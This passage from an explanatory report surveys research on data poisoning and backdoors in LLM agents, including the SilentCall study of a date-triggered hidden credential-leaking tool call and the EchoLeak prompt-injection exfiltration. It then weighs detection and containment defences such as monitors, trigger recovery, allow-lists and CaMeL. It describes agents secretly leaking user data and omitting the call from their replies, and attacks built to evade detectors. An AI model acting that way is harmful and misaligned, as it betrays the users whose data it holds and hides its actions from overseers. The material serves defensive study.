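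The attack also succeeded more often on larger models, and Hu and colleagues expect that trend to continue in frontier models. Their evidence for this is weak because it comes from three small models trained on the same amount of text. The experiment measured whether the agent issued a command, and involved no private data or theft.

### Why the thresholds are not interchangeable

*SilentCall* (2026) used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool without mentioning it in the reply. Across 161 runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. The share did affect secrecy, because once poisoned examples outnumbered harmless ones, the agent began making the call on ordinary requests too.

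*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests was enough to give the attack a success rate above 90%. The dataset had 4,500 such examples, so 2% is 90 examples, or about 0.4% of all 24,500 training examples.

| Study | Poisoned material | Planted behaviour | Result with more poison | Result with less |
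|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining documents | Gibberish | 250: works | 100: fails |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples, GPT-3.5 | Switching to German | 50–90: passes 80% | Fewer: below 80% |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning examples | Ending refusals | 90: over 90% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples | Obeying marked instructions | 500: about as good as 2,000 | 100: about 7% with StruQ |
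| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning examples | Unmentioned tool call | 750: lowest number that works | Below 750: fails |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Whole traces, τ-Bench | Leaking customer details | 100: 97% | 80: 1% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Single steps, WebArena | Leaking the user's goal | 454: 99% | 225: first successes |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining documents | Running a program, injected trigger | About 500,000: 10.5% | 2,500: 1.4% |

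The table's rows count different things, so the smallest number isn't the danger level. A poisoned pretraining document averaged 1,680 tokens in the 250-document study, while a WebArena example is one step of a task. Success might mean garbled text, a leak or one command in 32 tries. The last row's lower result also comes from a single training run. Another run with 500,000 documents reached 20%, twice the average in the table, so chance affects the results a lot.

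The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on training settings the attacker can't see. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 16, the number needed for the attack to work more than 80% of the time rose from 20 to 90. Later training can make that number irrelevant by disabling the backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training switched off the backdoor that had worked more than 90% of the time.

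An assessor can't certify a dataset as safe just because an outsider contributed fewer than, say, 100 examples. But someone who can add several hundred examples to a fine-tuning set has enough for most of the attacks in the table, however large the rest of the set is. For pretraining, the evidence suggests that 250 poisoned documents are enough to implant a crude behaviour, and that manipulating an agent's actions takes very many more.

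### Real cases

Matsuoka reviewed published evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of the complete attack he describes, in which a message activates a dormant behaviour in a system and agents then do large-scale damage. His scenario is broader than a backdoor leaking one firm's files, so a smaller case could have fallen outside it. But he also writes that no recorded incident combines a dormant implant with its later activation. This is somewhat reassuring, but a successful leak of this kind would be hard to notice and harder to trace to the model's training.

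Prompt injection by itself has a much longer record. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work e-mail and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in January 2025 and reported it privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. An outsider sent an employee an e-mail containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then contacted that address automatically, which sent the data out without the employee clicking anything.

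Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public learned of it in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but it was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft said it had no evidence of malicious use. EchoLeak did not require poisoning Copilot's model, and Willison (2025) described it on the day of disclosure as an extended form of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

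Standard threat catalogues make the combination easy to overlook because they sort threats by type of attack. Chu criticises existing taxonomies for sorting threats this way. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, has separate entries for prompt injection and for data and model poisoning. NIST also classifies the two separately, as does ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. An assessor can still use these lists by following one attack across several entries. Reddy and Gujral did this for EchoLeak, whose steps fell under prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling and disclosure of sensitive information. For a combined attack, the assessor would add poisoning at the start of the chain.

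### Is poisoning worth an attacker's trouble?

A sceptic would say that an attacker should skip the poisoning and just send the e-mail, because researchers have shown that injected instructions can steal data without a poisoned model. Willison lists 17 products in which they had done this, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Willison (2025) later added Google's coding tool Antigravity, where text on a web page led the agent to collect a user's credentials and send them out.

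An injection is also easy to improve, because an attacker whose e-mail fails can reword it and try again the next day. Poison has to be in place before training, perhaps months ahead, and the attacker may never learn whether it worked. An attacker who combines the two has to reach both the training data and the deployment, and every extra step can fail. Suppose, to use invented odds, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that the poison gets into the data, a 1 in 2 chance that it survives later training and a 1 in 20 chance that the intended victim uses the resulting model. Even if the trigger always worked, the attack would succeed only once in 400 attempts. An ordinary injection that works 2% of the time would be eight times as likely to succeed with a single e-mail.

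The sceptic is right about agents that still obey ordinary injections, but better defences against injection make poisoning more worthwhile. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, SecAlign stopped nearly all ordinary phishing injections but almost none that came with the trigger. A backdoor also lasts, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Microsoft, by contrast, could fix EchoLeak for every customer at once.

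Planting a backdoor and then triggering it is sometimes easier than it sounds. An attacker who publishes a model can wait to see who installs it and choose victims from among them, which removes all three hurdles in that calculation. If the trigger is ordinary wording or a common file path, the victim supplies it. Matsuoka adds that someone other than the person who planted the backdoor may use it, after buying or discovering the trigger.

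This reply has weak points too. Chen and colleagues tested small models without tools, and they acknowledge that the attack's robustness depends on the poison rate. Poisoning can get an attacker past a model's training to resist injections, but vendors fixed most of the cases on Willison's list by closing the route through which data left, and a backdoored agent couldn't use a closed route either.

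The letting agency should therefore start by checking whether its assistant obeys ordinary injections, since an attacker would try those first. If the assistant resists them, the agency should give more attention to the possibility of a backdoor.

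## Checking training data and downloaded models for backdoors

The checks a defender can run depend on what they can access. The letting agency can watch what its assistant does, and it can examine the weights if it runs the model itself. The vendor can also examine the fine-tuning data. A site that hosts models for download may be able to train extra models for comparison.

*SilentCall*, a September 2026 study by researchers at the company Armada, tests four detection methods on the same backdoored agents, which makes it especially useful here.

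### SilentCall: a tool call that the reply never mentions

The attacker in this study trains a model for coding agents and publishes it. The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software work by running commands, and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the system message gives a date before 2026. In the poisoned version, the date is in 2026 and the assistant makes an extra tool call that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. The rest of the conversation is identical, so the assistant's reply mentions only the work the user asked for.

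The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on both versions of 3,181 conversations. The models made the malicious call in at least 99.6% of 1,000 test requests when the date was in 2026, and at most 0.6% of the time with earlier dates. With sampling randomness turned off, none of the replies mentioned the call. A model without this training, shown the same call in its context, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The backdoored models therefore learned not to mention it, although nothing in the training explicitly rewarded silence.

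The 161 runs mentioned earlier all used the smaller model, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The researchers counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests, which happened in 63 runs. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it was commonly installed only with about 1,000 or more.

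Chance also affected how often the attack worked. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned examples and the same clean data ended with nearly identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer can't tell from the loss whether the model has learned a backdoor.

The clean examples keep the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 backdoors installed using at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of the 27 installed using more poisoned examples than clean ones. With just 795 clean examples, the median backdoored model made the malicious call on 94% of ordinary requests, which anyone who logged its calls would notice.

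The 750-example floor applies to one model, one trigger and one malicious call.

### Tracing where the data and weights came from

The easiest check is to ask the vendor for records. For each dataset, they should know its source, its version, when someone downloaded it and who has changed it since. For traces, the vendor should also know which teacher model produced them and which sites it visited. For a model, the record should cover the original weights and everyone who fine-tuned, merged or compressed them.

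A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, makes part of this record easy to verify. Any change to the file changes the hash, so if the original publisher provides one, the vendor can confirm that it has the same file. This catches a dataset altered after publication or a model replaced with a doctored copy.

Compressed copies of models need particular care. *SilentCall* points out that people quickly compress and redistribute released models, and many local users run these versions. To avoid a copy that a stranger has tampered with, a firm can get the compressed version from the original developer or make its own.

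Records can't reveal poison that was there from the start. If the publisher planted the backdoor, the hash will still match. The model card, the description published with a model, can also give a false account of the training. Checking records mostly takes staff time, but a vendor that never kept any may be unable to reconstruct them. After an attack, good records also show which other models trained on the same bad data.

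**A model file that contains no malware can still contain a backdoored model.** Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. An attacker can put malware in a model file so that loading the file runs the attacker's program. Malware scanners check for this, and some file formats prevent it by storing only numbers.

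A backdoor is stored in the model's weights, which are numbers, so a file containing the SilentCall backdoor needs no malicious program for a scanner to find. The model generates the malicious command as text, and the agent's software executes it like any other tool call. A safe file format protects the computer while it loads the model, but not from the model's later tool calls.

### Screening the training examples

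Anyone who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples, but the perplexity filters and most of the guardrail models described earlier did badly at this. Zhang and Pei cite a method in which AI agents write trigger phrases that fit the context, and these phrases evaded detectors based on GPT models.

Even a fairly good detector can leave a lot of poison behind. Suppose the letting agency's vendor has 10,000 traces, of which 100 are poisoned. Its detector catches 70% of poisoned traces and has a false-positive rate of 5%:

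poisoned traces flagged = 0.70 × 100 = 70

clean traces flagged = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

poisoned traces left = 100 − 70 = 30

Only about 12% of the 565 flagged traces are poisoned. If the vendor discards all 565, it keeps 9,435 traces, and the poison rate falls from 1% to about 0.3%.

Whether the remaining 30 are dangerous depends on the attack. On τ-Bench, 80 poisoned traces had almost no effect, so 30 would probably have failed. But if the attacker had planted 400, the same detector would have left 120, more than the 100 that produced a 97% success rate.

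Reading the flagged traces is often better than just deleting them. Reading 565 traces at five minutes each would take about 47 hours, but a single confirmed attack could lead the vendor to the website or contributor responsible. The vendor could then remove everything from that source, including traces the detector missed.

Listing every outside address in the traces might be quicker still. All the poisoned examples in *SilentCall* sent data to the same address, and none of the clean ones did, so a list would have shown one unfamiliar address thousands of times. It would help less if the attacker used many addresses or hid the leak in a service the agent normally uses.

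### Why a clean test result says little

Someone without the training data can still run the model and watch what it does. If a harmful action never occurs in n independent tests, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to requests like the ones tested.

One of the smaller SilentCall models made malicious calls on 99.7% of requests dated 2026, but made none in 1,000 requests dated before 2026. Someone who tested only with the earlier dates could reasonably have put the rate below 0.3%.

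Alignment benchmarks, which measure qualities such as truthfulness and social bias, fail for the same reason. *SilentCall* tried four of them, comparing each poisoned model with a control trained only on the clean conversations. On TruthfulQA, the larger poisoned model scored 55.6% and the control 55.3%. The model had scored 67.0% before any fine-tuning, so a tester who compared only the scores before and after might have blamed the poison for a drop caused almost entirely by ordinary fine-tuning.

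On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the poisoned models scored slightly better than the controls. The only large difference was on BBQ, a test of social bias, where the larger poisoned model scored 84.6% and its control 92.3%. The smaller model had no such gap, and the researchers couldn't rule out chance because they had only one control per model size. Benchmarks can miss a conditional backdoor because they average a model's behaviour over ordinary requests, and the backdoor doesn't change most of that behaviour.

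**High-temperature probing** can expose some backdoors without the trigger. Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. When the researchers gave the models ordinary requests at a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models made the malicious call 2% to 4% of the time. The controls never made it in 12,000 trials at high temperatures. The researchers propose flagging a model if it makes the malicious call in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials, which would have caught all six poisoned versions.

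Anyone who has the weights can easily run this test, but the researchers knew which call to look for. They suggest a classifier could recognise unknown malicious calls but didn't test this. Their own classifier flagged 16% of legitimate calls at normal settings, so a signal of 2% to 4% could easily be lost among the false alarms.

### Checking each tool call as it happens

The remaining behavioural check in *SilentCall* doesn't require the weights. A small classifier labels each tool call safe, warning or critical before it runs. A larger language model, the judge, then reads the conversation and decides whether each critical call serves the user's request. The researchers tested this monitor on 10,007 calls, 3,181 of them malicious.

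| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | False-positive rate | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The recommended version uses Qwen3.5-2B. At its false-positive rate, it would wrongly block about 17 calls a day for an agent making 1,000 legitimate ones. The delays might be shorter in practice because nearly a third of the test calls were attacks, all of which went to the judge.

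All 3,181 malicious calls were the same command in different conversations, so the 100% detection rate shows that the monitor reliably recognises that command, but not whether it would catch other kinds of theft. The smallest judge missed two attacks, both in conversations where the user was asking about cloud credentials and the malicious call seemed relevant. An attacker who steals the kind of data the agent normally handles may be harder to catch.

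A runtime monitor also can't show that a model is safe before it is used. It raises an alarm only when the backdoor activates, though it can still prevent the harm if it blocks the call.

### Recovering a trigger from the weights

If a defender could recover the trigger, they could test the model with it directly. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that tries to do this for open-weight models. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and it works in four steps:

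1. The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings and collects the text the model produces, some of which may come from its training data.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates causes a large change in the model's behaviour.

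The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger:

score = γ × attention to the candidate + δ × entropy of the output + ζ × log-probability of the normal answer

Attention measures how much the model draws on one part of the text when processing another, and entropy measures how unpredictable its output is. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight each sign. A trigger tends to score low because the model processes it somewhat separately from the rest of the prompt, gives a more predictable answer and departs from what it would normally write.

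The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced one fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt stated a certain year. In one of those five, the recovered text didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

These results are promising, but the sample is narrow because all 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and target sentence. With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. The scanner can find candidates without information about the attacker's goal, but step 4 requires a way to measure a change in behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. A scan for SilentCall would need to compare tool calls, which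 they didn't try.

**Testers may not need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor.** In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested with approximate triggers, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful replies. But approximate triggers don't always work. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases closely related to the trigger of a third-party backdoored model, but none of them set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel's group also warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near misses.

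Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover than fixed strings. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out what circumstances trigger a harmful action they already knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A scanner that looks for one recurring phrase would probably miss two backdoors cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026): one that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model, and another triggered by strings scattered through a conversation.

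### Inspecting the weights and internal activity

A defender can also compare a model's weights with those of the model it started from. *SilentCall* measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The biggest change in any group of weights was 2.2 times as large in the smaller poisoned model as in its clean control, and 1.46 times as large in the bigger poisoned model as in its control.

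Part of this difference arose because the poisoned models trained for about twice as many steps. At equal steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 for the smaller model and 1.25 for the larger one. The researchers suggest a cut-off of 1.3, so this measure alone would have missed the larger model. A second measure, based on the models' internal activity, separated the larger pair but barely separated the smaller pair.

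The audit is also hard to run on a stranger's model, because the defender has to know the publisher's training recipe. The controls in this experiment also used the clean half of the attacker's data. An outsider would have to find a substitute for that data, and the researchers didn't test how close a match it must be. Computing power is a smaller problem, since fine-tuning took at most half an hour on four data-centre GPUs.

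*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that does not need the attacker's data or recipe. It takes the difference between the suspect model's weights and the original model's, then scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly that difference acts on it. Ranking tokens by this score alone is nearly useless, because two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same original produce similar rankings (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean models and looks for the token that stands out most.

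The method ranks tokens without requiring the defender to run the suspect model. In tests on two small models, each with fewer than half a billion weights, the top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But two of the attacks Khilar designed to evade the method defeated it, and one of them did so without reducing the backdoor's success or the model's normal accuracy.

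Larger models may also be harder to inspect. Khilar cites a detector for backdoors in the weights that LoRA adds, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. In certain kinds of network, an attacker can provably hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of the weights. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they may not apply to someone who can only poison the training data.

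Other methods look at internal activity while the model runs. Matsuoka describes simple classifiers, called linear probes, that predicted a test model's misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99%. Their designers didn't need to know the trigger, but the probes can raise an alarm only if the trigger appears. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified triggered prompts almost perfectly from the internal features of models whose triggers the researchers already knew. But the features that indicated a trigger didn't always control the behaviour, so finding them may not be enough to disable the backdoor.

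### Defensive poisoning

A developer who suspects a dataset but can't find the poisoned examples may still be able to disable the backdoor. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) do this by planting their own backdoors. They add four made-up triggers to the training data, each in 1% of the examples and each paired with a reply of random words. They expect the model to represent the planted backdoors and the attacker's in a similar way, so that unlearning the planted ones also weakens the attacker's.

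After this training, they fine-tune the model on 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand:

loss = −log p(y | x) − λ log σ(p(y | x′) / p(z | x′))

Here y is the normal answer to request x, x′ is the same request with one of the defender's triggers, and z is the nonsense reply. The first term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour, and the second rewards the model for giving the normal answer despite the trigger, with λ set to 0.1.

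Kim and Lee tested four kinds of backdoor trigger. The table gives the range of results for a backdoor that made the model abusive, with 20% of the data poisoned.

| Measure | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Qwen3, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 83.5–96.3% | 48.6–87.6% |
| Attack success, after fine-tuning on 128 clean examples alone | 1.8–94.5% | 7.3–79.8% |
| Attack success, after defensive poisoning | 0–0.9% | 0–0.5% |
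| Good answers to normal requests, clean model | 57.8% | 90.4% |
| Good answers to normal requests, after defensive poisoning | 51.4–54.6% | 76.6–81.2% |

The defence nearly eliminated these attacks, but Qwen3 scored 9 to 14 percentage points lower on ordinary requests than an unpoisoned model. Weight mixing, which uses weights from a clean model, failed against one of the four triggers on Qwen3. Against the other three, it worked almost as well as the defence and preserved more of the model's ability.

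Defensive poisoning requires control of the training, so the vendor could use it but the letting agency probably couldn't. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) presents a similar idea, also for models that generate text. The behaviours that Kim and Lee planted, abuse and refusal, are not much like a hidden tool call. Whether the two kinds of backdoor would merge in an agent still needs to be tested.

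### Which checks researchers have tried on agents

| Check | What the defender needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail screening of traces | Training data | Agents' traces, by Boisvert and colleagues |
| Alignment benchmarks | A way to run the model, and a clean control | Backdoored agents in *SilentCall*; failed |
| High-temperature probing | Weights, and a way to recognise a bad call | Backdoored agents in *SilentCall* |
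| Runtime monitor | Tool calls and conversations | Agents' tool calls in *SilentCall* |
| Weight audit | Original weights and a matching clean control | Backdoored agents in *SilentCall* |
| Trigger recovery from leaked text | Weights | Text and code only, by Bullwinkel and colleagues |
| Trigger recovery without running the model | Weights, original weights and clean fine-tunes | Text only, by Khilar |
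| Defensive poisoning | Control of training | Text only, by Kim and Lee |

The table omits provenance checks because they verify a file's history, which matters equally for a chatbot and an agent. The letting agency could sensibly start with these checks and a log of every tool call. If it runs the model itself, it could also scan for triggers and run some high-temperature tests. A suspicious result would be a good reason to reject the model, but a clean one wouldn't justify giving the assistant access to more of the tenants' data.

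## Limiting what a triggered agent can do

No check on the data or the weights can rule out a backdoor, so anyone who deploys an agent also needs limits that still work after a backdoor is triggered. A good way to sort these limits is by whether they would work even if the attacker controlled everything the model wrote.

Adding a line to the system prompt that tells the letting agency's assistant never to send bank details to strangers helps only if the model follows it, and a backdoor can make the model ignore it. Instruction-hierarchy training has the same weakness, as SecAlign's results against Chen and colleagues' trigger showed. But the agency's mail server could block the assistant's messages to unknown addresses regardless of what the model writes.

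Some defences fall in between because they use a language model to decide which calls to allow. If the same model also runs the agent, one backdoor may compromise both the agent and the defence. A separate model from another developer is better, although it can still make mistakes.

### Restricting where data can go

An egress allow-list specifies the destinations an agent may contact. A gateway outside the agent's environment blocks connections to any other destination. If the list had contained only the real search provider, the gateway would have blocked Back-Reveal's disguised search. Zhang and Pei recommend these lists and a quota on how much each tool can send, but leave testing to future work.

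The allow-list has to cover everything that leaves the machine. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, October 2026) reports that a strict allow-list contained a backdoored agent in a sandbox, while partial network restrictions did not.

The main drawback is that the assistant can open only approved websites, and somebody has to approve each new one. The list also protects less as it grows, because some of the approved services will let strangers receive data through them. For example, the assistant's e-mails all go through the agency's own mail server, which has to be on the list, and from there they can reach anyone. An e-mail assistant therefore needs a list of permitted recipients as well as a list of permitted servers.

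### Keeping private data away from the ability to send

Zhang and Pei also recommend that no single task should be able to both read private memory and contact arbitrary addresses without explicit permission. The agency could do this with two agents, one that searches the web but holds no tenant data and one that reads the inbox but can't use the web. A member of staff would type "plumbers in Leeds" into the first and pass the results to the second. This works even if both agents have the same backdoor, provided the inbox agent never writes the search query, because it could include tenant data in the query. The drawback is an extra step whenever a job needs both agents.

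The software can also separate the two abilities in time by withdrawing a tool partway through a task. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, calls this a fence. In one of his examples, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an e-mail and summarises it for her. The e-mail tells the agent to fetch a web address that contains the number. If the software withdraws the fetch tool when the agent opens the e-mail, the fetch fails.

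To define what a fence achieves, Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The first agent is "relatively secure" if

leaks(agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent)

An assistant that sends Alice's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting can meet this definition, because an attacker could get the calendar with an ordinary request. The assistant fails to meet the definition if an injection also makes it send a password reset code, which the planned task never reveals.

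Dongol used proof-checking software to verify that a fence makes any plan relatively secure if it permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call, no later than the agent's first untrusted read. This holds against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. If the fence went up only after the agent read the e-mail, data already in the agent's memory could leak in between, even if the agent had not yet looked up any more secrets.

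The proof makes few assumptions about the model that reads the e-mail. It lets the attacker choose which text that model treats as an instruction, so a harmless-looking trigger phrase should be no more dangerous than an open command. But it assumes that each injection produces a single call, and that whether the model obeys doesn't depend on a secret or on the software's refusals. It also assumes that a trustworthy planner fixed the plan beforehand. A backdoor that reacts to the date or to the user's own request could act before the agent opens any e-mail, while it still has all its tools. To guard against that, the software should withdraw the sending tools before the agent first sees private data, whether or not it has read anything untrusted.

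Fences make an e-mail assistant much less useful, because an assistant that loses its send tool when it opens a message can't reply to it. Dongol points out that his definition doesn't measure this loss, since the reference agent loses the tool too. Software that blocked every tool call would therefore satisfy the definition.

### Checking and approving individual calls

A person can approve messages that the agent isn't allowed to send by itself, but the protection depends on exactly what the approval covers. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and her approval permits the next message whatever it says. An injected call sends her private data before her reply is sent. This uses up the approval, so the software then blocks her reply. If the approval covers only the exact recipient and text that Alice saw, the injected message fails unless it is identical to her reply.

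The software should build the approval screen from the tool call itself and show every recipient and attachment. It should not rely on a summary written by the model, because the backdoored models in *SilentCall* left the malicious call out of their replies.

Approval takes staff time. Suppose the letting agency's assistant writes 1,000 replies a day and checking one takes 30 seconds. Checking them all would take more than eight hours, and people who approve hundreds of harmless messages in a row will probably stop reading them. If only the 10% that go to new addresses need approval, checking takes 50 minutes.

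Software can also inspect the content of each call. Zhang and Pei propose flagging long unreadable strings and any text derived from stored private data, even when the request looks like a normal search. The simplest version compares outgoing text with the account numbers on file. This would stop an exact copy, but a model could alter the data to avoid a match. A stricter system treats everything the model writes after reading private data as private. FIDES, as Dongol describes it, labels content by how trusted and how confidential it is, then checks the labels on each call against a policy. Such rules don't depend on recognising the stolen data, but they will also hold up many harmless messages.

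The earlier tests on backdoored agents don't settle how well inspection works, because the monitor in *SilentCall* was tested on only one malicious command and the GPT-5 judges gave inconsistent results.

**Short-lived credentials** limit the damage from a leak. Instead of a permanent password to the mailbox, the assistant gets a digital pass that expires after a few minutes, so an attacker who obtains a leaked pass has little time to use it. But a backdoored assistant can misuse the pass while it is valid, so the pass's scope matters more than its lifetime. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised. A pass that opens only the conversation the assistant is answering would protect the rest of the inbox. The agency would need software to issue these passes, and the assistant would have to renew them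 during longer jobs.

### Designs that keep untrusted text away from the planner

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that warnings in the prompt and detectors for injected text are heuristics, so they can't guarantee that an attack will fail. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, is meant to provide a guarantee by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

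According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the design has three parts. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks security policies before every tool call.

Suppose someone at the letting agency asks the AI agent to send the landlord the roofer's price. The privileged model plans to find the roofer's e-mail, extract the price and send it to the landlord's address on file. The quarantined model then reads the e-mail and returns a price. An instruction hidden in the e-mail can make the quarantined model return the wrong price, but can't add a step to the plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, with task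 performance comparable to an ordinary agent's. AgentDojo tests injections, so the result isn't direct evidence that CaMeL works against backdoors.

A backdoor's effect depends on which model has it. In the quarantined model, it could falsify answers but couldn't call a tool. In the privileged model, it could put a malicious step in the plan. The attacker couldn't trigger it there with an e-mail, because that model never reads e-mails, but the user's wording or the date might trigger it. If the agency used the same downloaded model for both jobs, the quarantined and privileged models would both have the backdoor.

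CaMeL would still stop untrusted data from changing the plan, but that wouldn't help if the plan was malicious from the start. The interpreter's policies are more useful. A rule that bank details may go only to addresses on file would block the leak even if the privileged model had planned it. Somebody has to write that rule in advance, and the model must not be able to change it.

*PlanGuard* (2026) also relies on an isolated planner. The planner sees only the user's instruction and produces a reference set of expected actions. A second stage then checks what the agent tries to do against that set. An attacker who has poisoned the planner's training can still influence the set, although *PlanGuard* calls this "mathematically impossible" because the planner never sees outside text. The design needs two extra model calls, and *PlanGuard* acknowledges that the planner's isolation makes it harder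 to check details that depend on what the agent has read.

These designs suit tasks that can be planned in advance, but work poorly for agents that decide each step after seeing the last result. Dongol excludes such agents from his proofs because they have no fixed plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, some of whose features make it hard to prove strong guarantees about data flow. It also describes an advantage over ordinary sandboxing, which is that CaMeL can check where the contents of an e-mail came from. A sandbox that permits e-mail will let private data out in a plausible message.

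### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule for deciding what an agent may do without supervision. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: (A) process untrusted input, (B) access private data or sensitive systems, and (C) change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have its actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, except that C also covers actions such as deleting a file.

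Meta wrote the rule to address prompt injection and illustrates it with an e-mail assistant much like the letting agency's. The table adds what would happen if the model had a backdoor.

| Properties kept | Restriction on the e-mail assistant | Against prompt injection | With a backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads mail only from trusted senders | The attacker's text never arrives | Can still leak, if a trusted sender's wording or the date is the trigger |
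| A and C | Has no private data or sensitive systems | Nothing valuable to steal | Same, but it could send unwanted messages |
| A and B | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The stolen data can't leave | Same, if software enforces the limit and the person reads the draft |

All three versions satisfy the rule, but the first protects much less against a backdoor because it relies on keeping the attacker's text out. Meta's example of a coding agent that works across a company's internal systems has properties B and C. Its designers filter what it reads by author and want it to run with little human intervention. If the agent's model had a backdoor, the filter would do little to contain it.

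Meta also allows an agent's permissions to change during a session. The agent can start on the internet without private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. This should work even with a backdoored model, provided that the agent's memory contains no private data at the start, the software makes the change, and nothing can reverse it.

Meta warns that designs that follow the rule can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. It advises developers to combine the rule with other safeguards.

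### AgentSentry and ClawGuard

Some defences monitor an agent while it works, so a firm can add them without retraining the model. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to identify what caused each action. When a tool returns new text, AgentSentry re-runs the agent's next decision several times without executing anything. In one re-run, it replaces the user's request with a question about whether the new text is meant to control the agent. It then removes any passages the model has flagged and runs the decision again. If the agent proposes to forward an e-mail only when those passages are present, they probably caused the action. AgentSentry then removes them and lets the agent continue the user's task.

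On AgentDojo, attacks against three undefended models succeeded 26% to 39% of the time on average, and no attacks succeeded against AgentSentry. With 949 attempts per model, the true success rate against AgentSentry could be as high as 0.39%. AgentSentry intervened wrongly in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks, while its strongest competitor did so in more than 20%.

In harder tests, where the malicious action came long after the injection or built up from several sources, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also designed 36 attacks against AgentSentry's own mechanism. Of these, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and two of the 19 also worked on an agent protected by AgentSentry. Both supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction to remove. The defence also roughly doubled the time tasks took, from 17 to 38 seconds for harmless ones.

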